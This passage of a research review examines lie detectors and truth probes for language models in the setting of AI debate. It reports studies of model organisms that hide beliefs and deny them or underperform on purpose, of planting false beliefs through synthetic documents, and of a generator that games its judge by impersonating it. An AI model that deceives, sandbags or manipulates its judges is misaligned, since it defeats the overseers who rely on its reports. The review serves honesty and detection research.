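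They tested it alongside three other detectors: Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions, and a language model that reads the transcript and the reasoning written before the answer. With prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Results differed for 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a hidden trait. The models in one set, for example, behave as if they know the user's gender but deny this when asked. The table gives median balanced accuracy for the organisms and for prompted lies in the models they came from. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.

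| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The model that reads the reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the model organisms, at least partly because the researchers had discarded responses whose written reasoning did not reveal the hidden belief.

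In a follow-up test, an ordinary model received the gender secret through a prompt instead of training. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe stayed at chance. The older probe apparently can't detect this kind of lie at all. The newer one can, but fine-tuning weakens it even when researchers train a new probe for each organism. A detector that works on a prompted debater could likewise do worse on one trained for advocacy, and retraining the detector on simple lies about cities might not restore its performance.

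In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better results with more data and a larger probe. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, labelled by whether the model knowingly states a falsehood. Nearly all the falsehoods can be identified from the transcript itself, such as a misreported tool result, which makes them easy to label. Their most powerful probe, which they call axial, is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. For many tests, they append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtract the probe's score when the model's reply is "No." from its score when the reply is "Yes." Anything in the context that shifts both scores equally cancels out, which in a debate should include much of the persuasive style.

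Hollinsworth and colleagues' most striking test uses two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it and is lying. The transcripts have the same structure once the written reasoning is removed, yet the probe separates them with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set on other data, it catches 94% of the lies and wrongly flags 3% of the honest denials. Because the two models have different weights, almost any direction might separate them to some extent, but a chance difference would be unlikely to match a threshold set on other data this well. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that their probes also work in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' did not, so the earlier probes' poor results may reflect their training data and size more than a lack of information in the activations. The dataset is limited because most of its scenarios are simple or artificial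 and the models under test wrote almost none of the text.

### Directions from characters and from knowledge

Al Zami and colleagues built a deception probe without using labelled lies. They had a model play deceptive and honest characters, averaged its activations for each group, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. The resulting persona direction should point from honest characters towards deceptive ones. They extended an existing set of characters with ten more, including some who know an answer and deny it. On five Liars' Bench datasets for Llama-3.3-70B, the direction from the extended set had an average AUROC of 0.899, against 0.682 for the benchmark's own probe. The method also did well on Gemma and moderately well on Mistral, but it failed on Qwen, even when the researchers got Qwen to play the roles more convincingly.

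Part of this success comes from the wording of the responses. A direction built only from the new characters flagged 88% of the lies about hazardous knowledge, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest replies that claimed to know, so it was apparently detecting the wording of a denial. To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721 on these responses, which was within the range expected from random directions. The central 95% of scores from 1,000 random directions reached 0.733. On Mistral, one persona direction scored above the random range, so wording does not fully explain the results for every model.

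Their knowledge direction did better on this test. They built it by writing the same denial after questions the model can answer and after questions nobody can answer, such as unrecorded details of real places, then taking the difference between the averages. On the identical replies, it scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, where the random range ended at 0.755. It scored slightly above the random range on Qwen but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. However, the lies and honest denials followed different questions, so the direction could still reflect a difference between the questions.

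Persuasion creates a similar problem for persona directions, because advocates for either side sound alike. A direction that responds to a deceptive character's manner could give a high score to a correct speech for Canberra, and then only the comparison with the speech for Sydney would be useful. The knowledge direction fits debate poorly because it separates a model that knows an answer from one that doesn't, and the debater knows the capital of Australia whichever side it defends.

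### Detectors applied to a debate

Researchers do not appear to have tested any of these detectors on debates where the sides are openly assigned and the correct answer is known. We can still work out what a detector should do if it responds mainly to one cue. The table compares three speeches with a plain lie told on instruction.

| Main cue | Speech for Sydney | Speech for Canberra | Sydney debater concedes | Told to lie, says "Sydney" |
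|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims the model would reject | High | Low | Low | High |
| An instruction to deceive | Low | Low | Low | High |
| An intention to mislead | Unclear | Low | Low | High |
| Persuasive style | High | High | Lower | Low |
| Departing from the role | Low | Low | High | Low |

Most of the evidence comes from the final column, where the first three cues all give the same result. Debates would separate them better. Most of the evidence on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe suggests that it detects the instruction, though the Boeing case weakly suggests the cue in the last row. If it does detect the instruction, the probe would score both sides of a debate about equally, and a low score for the Sydney speech would not be evidence that the model believes what the speech says.

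The FIBS probes are the most likely to respond to false claims, since their labels concern falsehoods directly. A follow-up question also gives them a single statement to classify instead of a whole speech. But the honest answer to "Did you respond truthfully?" is unclear for a debater, which could reasonably answer yes because it argued its assigned side and everyone knew the side was assigned. "Is the answer you defended correct?" would be a clearer question, since the assignment doesn't change its answer. The "Did you lie?" probe has the same ambiguity, and its training examples contain no case in which someone says false things openly and by agreement.

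The row for intention is unclear because the judge knows the debater was assigned its side. A speech can aim to convince the judge of something false without deceiving anyone about what the speaker is doing. An experimenter could test whether this matters by telling the debater, in some runs, that the judge thinks it chose its side freely. If the detector's scores rose only in those runs, while the speeches stayed similar, the detector would be responding to something closer to an intention to mislead.

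### What shows that the model believes otherwise

Every row that mentions what a model would reject assumes that the model still holds its default answer during the debate. Critics of lie detection have long objected to such assumptions. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann object partly because truth probes fail on negated statements, which shows that a probe can score well on its training examples without tracking truth.

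Smith and colleagues question whether outputs labeled deceptive are deceptive. They argue that false outputs can be a conditioned response, like an opossum playing dead. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Role-play also makes deception hard to label. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach in one MASK scenario, it added descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When told that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

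The most important objection for debate is that a prompt may change what the model believes. In a test modelled on the convincing game, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It rarely said otherwise under ordinary questioning, and they conclude that the prompt had changed its belief about its identity. If so, its false statement would not be a lie, and a detector should not flag it. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. Arguing an assigned side in a debate is more like pretending, since the prompt tells the model to defend Sydney as the capital but doesn't state that it is. The arguments that accumulate afterwards could still change the model's answer, as they did for the models Geng and colleagues studied.

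Cooney and colleagues designed their model organisms partly in reply to these objections. They surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They required their own organisms to show the hidden belief in their written reasoning, then tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, a model that secretly takes the user to be a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French with "je suis allée", using the feminine ending. Their organisms based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden gender in 78% of such tests, and models trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

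This is better evidence than a false answer alone, but it is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model believes something it denies is already a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only verify lies that some method can expose. Written reasoning may also misrepresent what the model computes.

Factual debates are an easier case because there is no hidden goal to uncover and an experimenter can get the model's default answer by asking. If a model states a fact once the pressure has been removed from the context, with as little else changed as possible, Hollinsworth and colleagues credit it with the same belief under pressure. Smith and colleagues dispute that step, so it needs its own test. In a test modelled on the French translation, an experimenter could ask the Sydney debater, halfway through the debate, to plan a day trip to the Australian parliament.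 An itinerary for Canberra would show, without relying on a probe, that the fact still guides what the model does. An itinerary for Sydney would be harder to interpret, because the model might only be staying in its role.

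## What character training does to the truth representation

Every chat model discussed so far has already gone through post-training, in which developers teach a base model to follow instructions, answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. This large change to the weights gives a first indication of how easily a truth direction changes. Researchers have also probed models after further training that gave them a particular character, made them broadly harmful or taught them specific falsehoods.

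### Ordinary post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two models trained from it. One had only been trained to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning), and the other was the fully post-trained Instruct model. They showed each model four labelled statements and a fifth that it had to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They fitted a difference-of-means direction at the last token of this prompt on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. They also shifted activations along the direction, as Marks and Tegmark had done, and measured the effect on a scale where 1 meant a complete switch of verdict.

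The table gives the results for the Instruct model, using its own direction and the base model's.

| Test statements | Accuracy, own direction | Accuracy, base direction | Intervention effect, own | Intervention effect, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
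| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Assorted facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's truth direction worked about as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own. Du and colleagues found the same for the model with only supervised fine-tuning and for Mistral-7B. The refusal direction, which they obtained by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, did not carry over as well. The Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8%. Post-training can therefore change a direction substantially, and this kind of test can detect the change.

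However, the truth direction in this experiment may not be purely about truth. Every true statement called for the answer "TRUE", and the researchers took their reading just before the model answered, so the direction that survived could represent either the statement's truth or the answer the model was about to give. Ying and colleagues also found that probes transferred less well to sycophantic lies after chat training, which is another reason not to generalise from plain statements.

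### Fifteen historical personas

Post-training teaches a model to behave like a helpful assistant but rarely to hold unusual views about the world. Sturgeon and colleagues used historical characters, who do hold such views, to test whether adopting a persona changes a truth probe's output. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin should accept that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which was respectable physics in 1882 but is false.

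The study used 15 personas: ten real people, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 "era-believed" falsehoods, which the character would probably have accepted, and 120 "era-false" ones on matching topics, which the character would have rejected. Both sets are false today, so a difference between their scores can't come from a difference in truth. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, with a partial repeat on Qwen 3 8B.

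The researchers induced the personas in four ways and added a fifth condition with no historical character.

- A system prompt describes the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- In-context learning supplies up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights on 300 answers in character.
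- Open Character Training starts from a short written constitution for the character. The model learns to prefer responses written under that constitution to its own out-of-character responses, then trains on descriptions of itself in character.
- Emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

Prompting and fine-tuning produced convincing characters. When asked for details such as their name and birthplace, prompted models answered in character 100% of the time and fine-tuned models 98.4%. In-context learning reached only 50.4%, and the more obscure characters sometimes did not appear at all. Emergent misalignment was mild in Llama, where 6% of answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none.

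Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and applied them to the final token of each new statement, which they placed in the user's turn. Their calibrated scale sets the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1, and "lift" is the rise in a falsehood's score on that scale. They also tested behaviour in two ways. In the challenge test, they wrote a false claim into the model's previous turn and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the answer defended the claim. In the generalisation test, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model reasoned from it.

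### Three trained models, three different lifts

The headline results for Llama 3.3 70B suggest that the three kinds of fine-tuning had increasingly large effects on the truth scores.

| Training | Lift | What the lift measures | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | Rise in era-believed falsehoods | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | Rise in era-believed falsehoods minus rise in era-false ones, layer 30 | 62% | 70% |
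| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Rise in falsehoods that deny atrocities or praise those responsible, layer 56 | 56% | 82% |

The third column shows that the lifts are not directly comparable. The figure for Open Character Training is a difference between two kinds of falsehood, and it was measured at an earlier layer than the figure for emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on bare statements had an AUROC of 0.92 on chat-format statements at layer 56 but was near chance at layers 24 to 30, so layer 56 is the safer place to measure. At that layer, the gap was +0.201 for Open Character Training and within 0.04 of zero for persona fine-tuning, so the two methods still differ in Llama when compared on the same measure.

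In Qwen, both methods moved the scores in the same direction, but which one moved them more is less certain because it depends on the probe. With a probe refitted to each trained model, the gap was +0.089 for Open Character Training and +0.047 for persona fine-tuning. With the original model's frozen probe, the gaps were +0.050 and +0.089, respectively.

The average rise of 0.28 under emergent misalignment covers only two of the 13 categories of falsehood tested: denials of historical atrocities, whose readings rose by 0.29, and endorsements of figures such as Hitler and Stalin, whose readings rose by 0.27. Some of the endorsements are value judgements, so a change in their readings need not be a change in factual knowledge, but the denials are factual claims and their readings rose about as much. Readings for conspiracy theories rose by 0.16. Readings for the two control categories of ordinary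 facts, with falsehoods such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", rose by only 0.01, and the claim of a debater assigned to Sydney is much closer to these.

The misaligned model's behaviour did not follow this pattern. It defended claims at high rates in every category, including the ordinary facts whose scores had barely changed, and the relation between lift and defend rate across the 13 categories was not statistically significant. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the challenge test detected a general rigidity. A model that defends "Paris is the capital city of Germany" may have become more rigid without any change in how it represents the fact.

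Persona fine-tuning made the models more selective about which claims they defended. They defended 64.9% of claims that were true and accepted in the character's era, 14.2% of era-believed falsehoods and only 0.5% of era-false claims. They often withdrew a claim while staying in character. A claim's score also partly predicted whether the models would defend it. The chance that a model defended an era-believed claim rose from about 7% when the claim scored one standard deviation below the average to 27% when it scored one standard deviation above. The change in a claim's score showed the same relation, so the relation does not simply reflect how plausible each claim sounded before training.

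Open Character Training affected true statements too. With refitted probes, the scores of modern truths that the character's era had rejected fell relative to those of truths that the era accepted. The frozen probe did not confirm this drop, but the trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

The amount of training does not explain why emergent misalignment produced a higher defend rate than character training. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 examples in the character of Ada Lovelace, matching the number of examples of bad medical advice and the training settings used for emergent misalignment. The defend rate was 3.3% for Lovelace and 45.8% for emergent misalignment. The lift was +0.17 for Lovelace and, in this comparison, +0.44 for emergent misalignment. The lifts are harder to compare because they come from different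 statements, historical beliefs for Lovelace and claims about atrocities for emergent misalignment.

### Rotation without loss

Fine-tuning also rotated the truth direction, and the size of the rotation depended on the method and the layer. The table compares the direction fitted in the original model with the one fitted after training.

| Training | Model and layer | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
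| Persona fine-tuning | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 30 | 0.97 | 14° |
| Persona fine-tuning | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | 0.82 | 35° |
| Open Character Training | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | 0.40 | 66° |
| Emergent misalignment | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | 0.58 | 55° |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen 3 8B, layer 24 | 0.49 | 61° |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen 2.5 14B, layer 32 | 0.35 | 70° |

The amount by which training rotates the truth direction is a poor guide to how harmful or deep the change is. Sturgeon and colleagues take the difference between 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.97 for persona fine-tuning as a sign that emergent misalignment reshapes a worldview while persona fine-tuning only selects a character, but those two figures come from different layers. At layer 56, persona fine-tuning also rotated the direction noticeably, and Open Character Training rotated it more than emergent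 misalignment did.

Refitted probes could still distinguish true from false statements despite the rotation. In the misaligned models, they plateaued at the same high level as in the original models, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.99 on the test statements. After persona fine-tuning, which included extra personas based on fictional and contemporary characters, 30 refitted probes classified true and false statements with about 96% accuracy.

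The frozen probes give less consistent results. For emergent misalignment in Llama, the frozen probe showed a larger lift on atrocity denial than the refitted probe (+0.48 against +0.29). For Open Character Training, the frozen probe showed a smaller lift than the refitted probe at layer 56 (+0.04 against +0.201).

Calibration may explain the discrepancy. Suppose the average scores of true and false statements were 10 units apart before training, and a set of falsehoods moved 0.4 units towards the true side. On a scale calibrated to those averages, the lift is 0.04. If training also brought the averages to within 1 unit of each other along the old direction, the same movement is a lift of 0.4 on a scale calibrated to the new averages. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the old direction but recalculated the averages in the trained model, the gap rose from +0.04 to +0.39 and was positive for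 all 15 personas. They conclude that the shift does lie along the old direction. But part of the larger figure could come from the averages moving closer together rather than from the falsehoods moving further.

A separate check is more reassuring and suggests that some of the change in the truth scores is real. The falsehoods a character would accept differ from those it would reject in ways other than their truth scores, and a refitted probe might have picked up those differences. The researchers therefore found the direction that best separated the two sets and removed it from the activations. In Llama, 61% of the gap for Open Character Training remained, and the gap was still positive for every persona.

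### Why a persona prompt moved so little

Prompting a persona did change the raw scores. At layer 30, every category of statement, including plainly true ones, scored lower with the character prompt than without it, but era-believed falsehoods fell the least. At layer 56, the change in their score exceeded the change for era-false statements by 0.86 on the uncalibrated scale, about the same as under persona fine-tuning (0.93). Era-believed falsehoods still scored close to the other falsehoods and did not move into the range of true statements.

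Much of this effect may come from the historical setting rather than the particular character. With in-context learning, 32 facts about the right person produced a gap of +0.88 at layer 30, but a mixture of facts about the other 14 characters produced +0.67. Encyclopaedia-style facts on unrelated subjects produced about +0.33. This pattern did not hold in Qwen, where only facts about the right person had a positive effect.

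These modest shifts look inconsistent with Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, where scores for the topic of a conversation reversed after a few exchanges. In a third experiment, reported in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had Claude write 20 system prompts to convince Llama 3.3 70B of a false fact, and used the most effective one. They then applied a truth probe to multiple-choice questions with either the true or the false answer appended. Except for the most outrageous falsehoods, the probe usually scored the false answer as true and the true one as false.

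| | Persona prompt | Conversation | Prompt asserting a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | Beliefs of the character's era | Answers about the conversation's topic | The asserted fact and its true counterpart |
| Context | Who the character is and what they could know | Several exchanges that develop the claims | A case for the fact, written to convince |
| Token read | End of a statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's answer | End of an answer in the model's turn |
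| Result | Era beliefs still score as false | Scores reverse on the topic | Scores usually reverse |

The difference in claims is probably the most important. A prompt that tells the model to be Darwin contains no argument for the aether, and a conversation about chakras barely changes the scores of general facts outside its topic. In both cases, claims that the context doesn't assert keep roughly the same scores. Asserting a claim in the context can reverse its score, even without a character, as the prompted facts show. This also fits Schouten and colleagues' finding that a premise stated in the text moves the scores of later statements.

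The choice of token seems less important. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their scoring with the statements in the model's own turn, as Slocum and colleagues had done, and report that the results did not change significantly. The conversation experiments still differed from both, because they applied the probe to a "Yes" or "No" in reply to a question. That token may carry more information about which answer suits the situation. The probes' training data also differed, since only Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day questions.

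No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so the explanation remains a conjecture. An easy test would be to have a model playing Darwin argue for the aether over several exchanges, then score both the aether claim and another belief of the era that nobody has mentioned. If only the aether claim moved towards the true region, assertion in the context would be the better explanation. The assigned claim is always in the context during a debate, so stable scores under a persona prompt give little reason to expect stable scores there.

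### False facts trained in through documents

The same study by Slocum and colleagues shows how far training can make a model accept a falsehood when that is the goal. Their main method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes a description of a world in which, say, cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then produces thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with it. They then train Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They implant 24 facts this way, one per model, and group them by plausibility.

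| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Holds | Fails to detect any |
| Before the cutoff, but conceivable | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Holds | Fails to detect 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing atmospheric methane | Mostly holds | Detects |
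| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gives way | Detects |

The challenges were much tougher than saying that experts disagree. In one, the prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Models with implanted beliefs often pushed back and cited details from the invented documents. Letting a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B reason for longer had no consistent effect either, although the researchers did not test reasoning beyond about 1,200 tokens.

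The successes with events after the cutoff are less impressive than they look, because the original Llama model already leaned towards the false versions of many of them. The true events were surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and in the false versions they had not happened.

Models trained on egregiously false facts treated them as true in some tasks but not others. The model trained on an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. Testing the model on only one of these tasks could have suggested that it accepted the law completely or not at all.

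The standard truth probe gave almost the same reading for facts in a system prompt and facts trained in through documents, scoring the false version of most facts as true in both cases. Under pressure, the model often abandoned the prompted beliefs but mostly kept the trained ones. A reversed score therefore doesn't show that a belief will last. It would be risky to treat a reversed score during a debate as proof that the debater has come to believe its assigned position, because a system prompt can produce the same reversal and a few challenges can undo it in the model's answers.

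The adversarial probe in the last column is a harder test. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a probe to separate true from false on every subject except the one it would be tested on. Because the true facts were implanted too, the probe could not succeed merely by recognising synthetic material. It detected the egregious and subtle falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. So another direction still distinguished many facts from genuine knowledge even though the standard probe scored them as true.

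That distinction may reflect traces of how the facts were taught rather than disbelief. Some features behind the adversarial probe responded to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did.

### One model for any false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new model for each fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept whatever fact a prompt supplied. They trained it on short tags that each stated a false fact, followed by a document consistent with that fact. They then tested it by putting a new false fact in the tag and giving the model a task that depended on it. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its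 source in either its answer or its written reasoning.

Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B. On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On questions about consequences and on rough numerical estimates, the model came close to models trained separately on each fact, except for events after its knowledge cutoff.

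The beliefs were weaker when someone contradicted them. In a push-back test, the user asked the model to reconsider and then claimed that authoritative references said the opposite. The model trained on a specific fact kept its belief more often than the prompt-conditioned one. Prompt conditioning also worked less well for egregious facts. It worked less well for events after the cutoff, too, although such events took hold easily in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. The prompt-conditioned model had no prior knowledge of these events and tended to attribute the facts to the prompt.

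The results were also less convincing in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training, it followed new tagged facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. It appears to have learned to obey the tag more than to treat the tagged text as knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into words the model is disposed to produce. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. When the original Qwen3-8B processed text asserting a tagged false fact, these words appeared far more than usual. In the prompt-conditioned model, they appeared no more than for true facts. This suggests that training reduced the model's internal signs of rejection, but the lens isn't a truth probe, and the absence of words about falsity is weaker evidence than a positive reading of truth.

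The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward responses that accepted the fact and never mentioned the tag. This raised the belief rate in most tests but, as they acknowledge, made the measure harder to trust. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the fact's source without accepting the fact any more than before.

### Saying something false and learning it as true

Comparing these studies does not show why some training changes truth scores, because both the amount of training and its content differed. Persona fine-tuning used 300 examples, with shared questions mostly about the character, memories and opinions, and had little effect on the truth scores of the claims tested. Synthetic document fine-tuning used 40,000 documents about one claim and usually reversed the scores.

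*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) controlled for content more closely. The researchers chose 12 recent events for which Qwen3.6-27B clearly preferred the true version, and produced two sets of false training answers for each. For the "instructed-false" set, the prompt was an instruction to answer according to the false version and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive-false" set, the prompt described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. The two sets covered the same kinds of questions at similar length, and the researchers removed the prompts before training.

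They then measured how much of the original belief survived. With s̄ₜ and s̄_f as the average probe scores of true and false statements about the event, and σ꜀ as the standard deviation of the scores of unrelated control prompts, the measure is

B = (s̄ₜ − s̄_f) / σ꜀

A positive B means that the true version still scores higher. After training, all the instructed-false models gave the false version in their answers, but many still had a clearly positive B. Most of the immersive-false models had a negative B. Both kinds of model learned to assert the same falsehoods, but the coherent story changed the truth scores more than the instruction did.

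Among the instructed-false models, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions also rose with surviving belief, as measured by B (r = 0.96). The immersive version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from asserting what the model still represents as false. However, the correlation covers only 12 facts. The immersive models were also less misaligned at the same value of B, so surviving belief cannot be the whole explanation.

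A related experiment shows that truth scores can change even when the model can still pick out the true answer. The same researchers trained the model on increasingly wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more wrong the training answers were, the less the probe separated answers of that kind from correct ones. The model also gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but when it had to choose between answers, its probabilities still favoured the correct one. This preference should have disappeared if the training had erased the relevant knowledge. The results fit better with a change in how the model represents correctness, or in the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers.

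The best-supported difference is that training a model on text that treats a falsehood as fact moves truth scores more reliably than training it to say the falsehood, especially when the falsehood is plausible and the text works out its consequences in many forms. Open Character Training may fall between the two, since it trains a whole outlook and has the model describe itself from within that outlook, but nobody has tested which of its stages moved the scores.

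Emergent misalignment doesn't fit this account. Training on bad medical advice raised the scores of statements denying atrocities, a subject far from the training data, so content alone can't explain the effect. Sturgeon and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 14B after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, which raised atrocity-denial scores by 0.23, compared with 0.41 for medical advice. The effect may also depend on incidental features of the data, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples and left only inconsistent internal signs. Fine-tuning on several reformatted versions of the same medical advice and repeating the probe measurements would show whether the change in truth scores is equally sensitive.

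## What rewarding a model for winning could do to its truth representation

The training described in the last section taught each model specific content, such as a character's outlook, bad medical advice or a false claim about concrete. In debate training, the content changes with the assigned position. The model defends Canberra in one debate and Sydney in the next, and each update makes it more likely to write whatever persuaded the judge.

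### Training a debater

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way. They first trained it to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, adding one instruction-following example for every two debate examples to preserve its general abilities. The model then debated copies of itself about short stories, under much the same rules as Khan and colleagues' debaters. For each question, they collected training data from one randomly chosen copy, then repeated the question and collected data from the other side, so the trained side was correct exactly half the time.

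Each training debate had five steps.

1. The model writes two alternative opening speeches for its assigned side.
2. Having seen the opponent's opening, it writes two alternative second speeches for each of its own openings, which gives four complete debates.
3. A judge, in this case a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, reads each debate and gives a probability that the model's assigned answer is correct.
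4. That probability is the reward for the second speech. The reward for an opening is the average over the two debates that follow from it.
5. An update shifts the model towards the better-rewarded speech in each pair.

The update is a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of responses. For two speeches y₀ and y₁ with rewards r(y₀) and r(y₁), the model should learn to prefer the first with probability

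P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(γ[r(y₀) − r(y₁)])

Arnesen and colleagues set γ to 7 for debates. Suppose one opening leads to judge probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65, and the other to 0.55 and 0.45. Their rewards are the averages, 0.70 and 0.50, so the target is σ(7 × 0.20) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80. A second constant, β = 0.5, limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. To match the target exactly, training would have to multiply the ratio of the first opening's probability to the second's by e^(1.4/0.5), or about 16.

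After two rounds of preference training, the model won 67% of its debates against other checkpoints, up from 31% before. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward accuracy. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants, which argue without an opponent, the consultants became more persuasive but the judge became no more accurate.

### A critic that attacks every solution

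In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition-style mathematics. The same weights are used for both a generator that solves the problem and a critic that argues against the solution. A weaker judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes accept it, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

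In this game, the generator chooses its own answers instead of having the researchers assign them, and the critic earns its reward from votes against those answers. Early in training, the critic often conceded when prompted to confirm correct solutions. Late in training, it rarely conceded, whichever prompt it had.

Without a critic, the generator's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to fool the judge, mostly by inserting text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not fall afterwards. About half of the training taught the same weights to attack solutions, most of them correct, yet the model could still solve the problems. This is some evidence that a model can learn to argue against correct answers without losing the ability to find them. But the other half of the training rewarded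 finding correct answers, at least as far as the judge could recognise them, and a debater assigned random sides is not trained to do that.

Both studies measured their debaters only through win rates, rewards and the accuracy of judges and solutions. A search found no studies that probe a debater's activations before and after such training, but the reward gives some indication of what to expect.

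### What random sides remove

Suppose the judge picks the correct answer in 76% of debates, as Khan and colleagues' model judges did. A debater free to choose its side would win 76% of the time arguing for Canberra and 24% arguing for Sydney, so the reward would push it strongly towards the truth. Kenton and colleagues saw this happen even when they told the generator to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower than without the instruction, but training brought it to about the same peak.

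A debater with an assigned side can't choose which answer to defend. Its stated answer is correct with probability ½ however well it argues, so that answer alone gives a reader no information about which side is true. Training updates don't link the stated answer to the truth either, because Arnesen and colleagues always compare two speeches for the same side, which cancels out the 52-point advantage of defending Canberra. When the model is assigned Sydney, if flatly asserting Sydney wins 24% of the time and admitting that the capital is Canberra wins 2%, the target preference for the assertion is σ(7 × 0.22), or 0.82, so the model learns to stop conceding.

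The cancellation depends on what each speech is compared with. If the researchers had compared every speech with the overall win rate of 0.50, correct-side speeches would have averaged 0.26 above it and wrong-side speeches 0.26 below. The model still could not have chosen its side, but its rewards would have carried information about which side was true.

A debater assigned a side at random can still choose accurate or inaccurate evidence for it, and a judge who checks the evidence can reward accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues highlighted verified quotations for their judge, and their debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words after training. Training of this sort can therefore make a debater's conclusions depend less on the facts while making its evidence depend more on them. A truth probe applied only to the two candidate answers would miss the change in evidence.

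### What knowing the truth is worth

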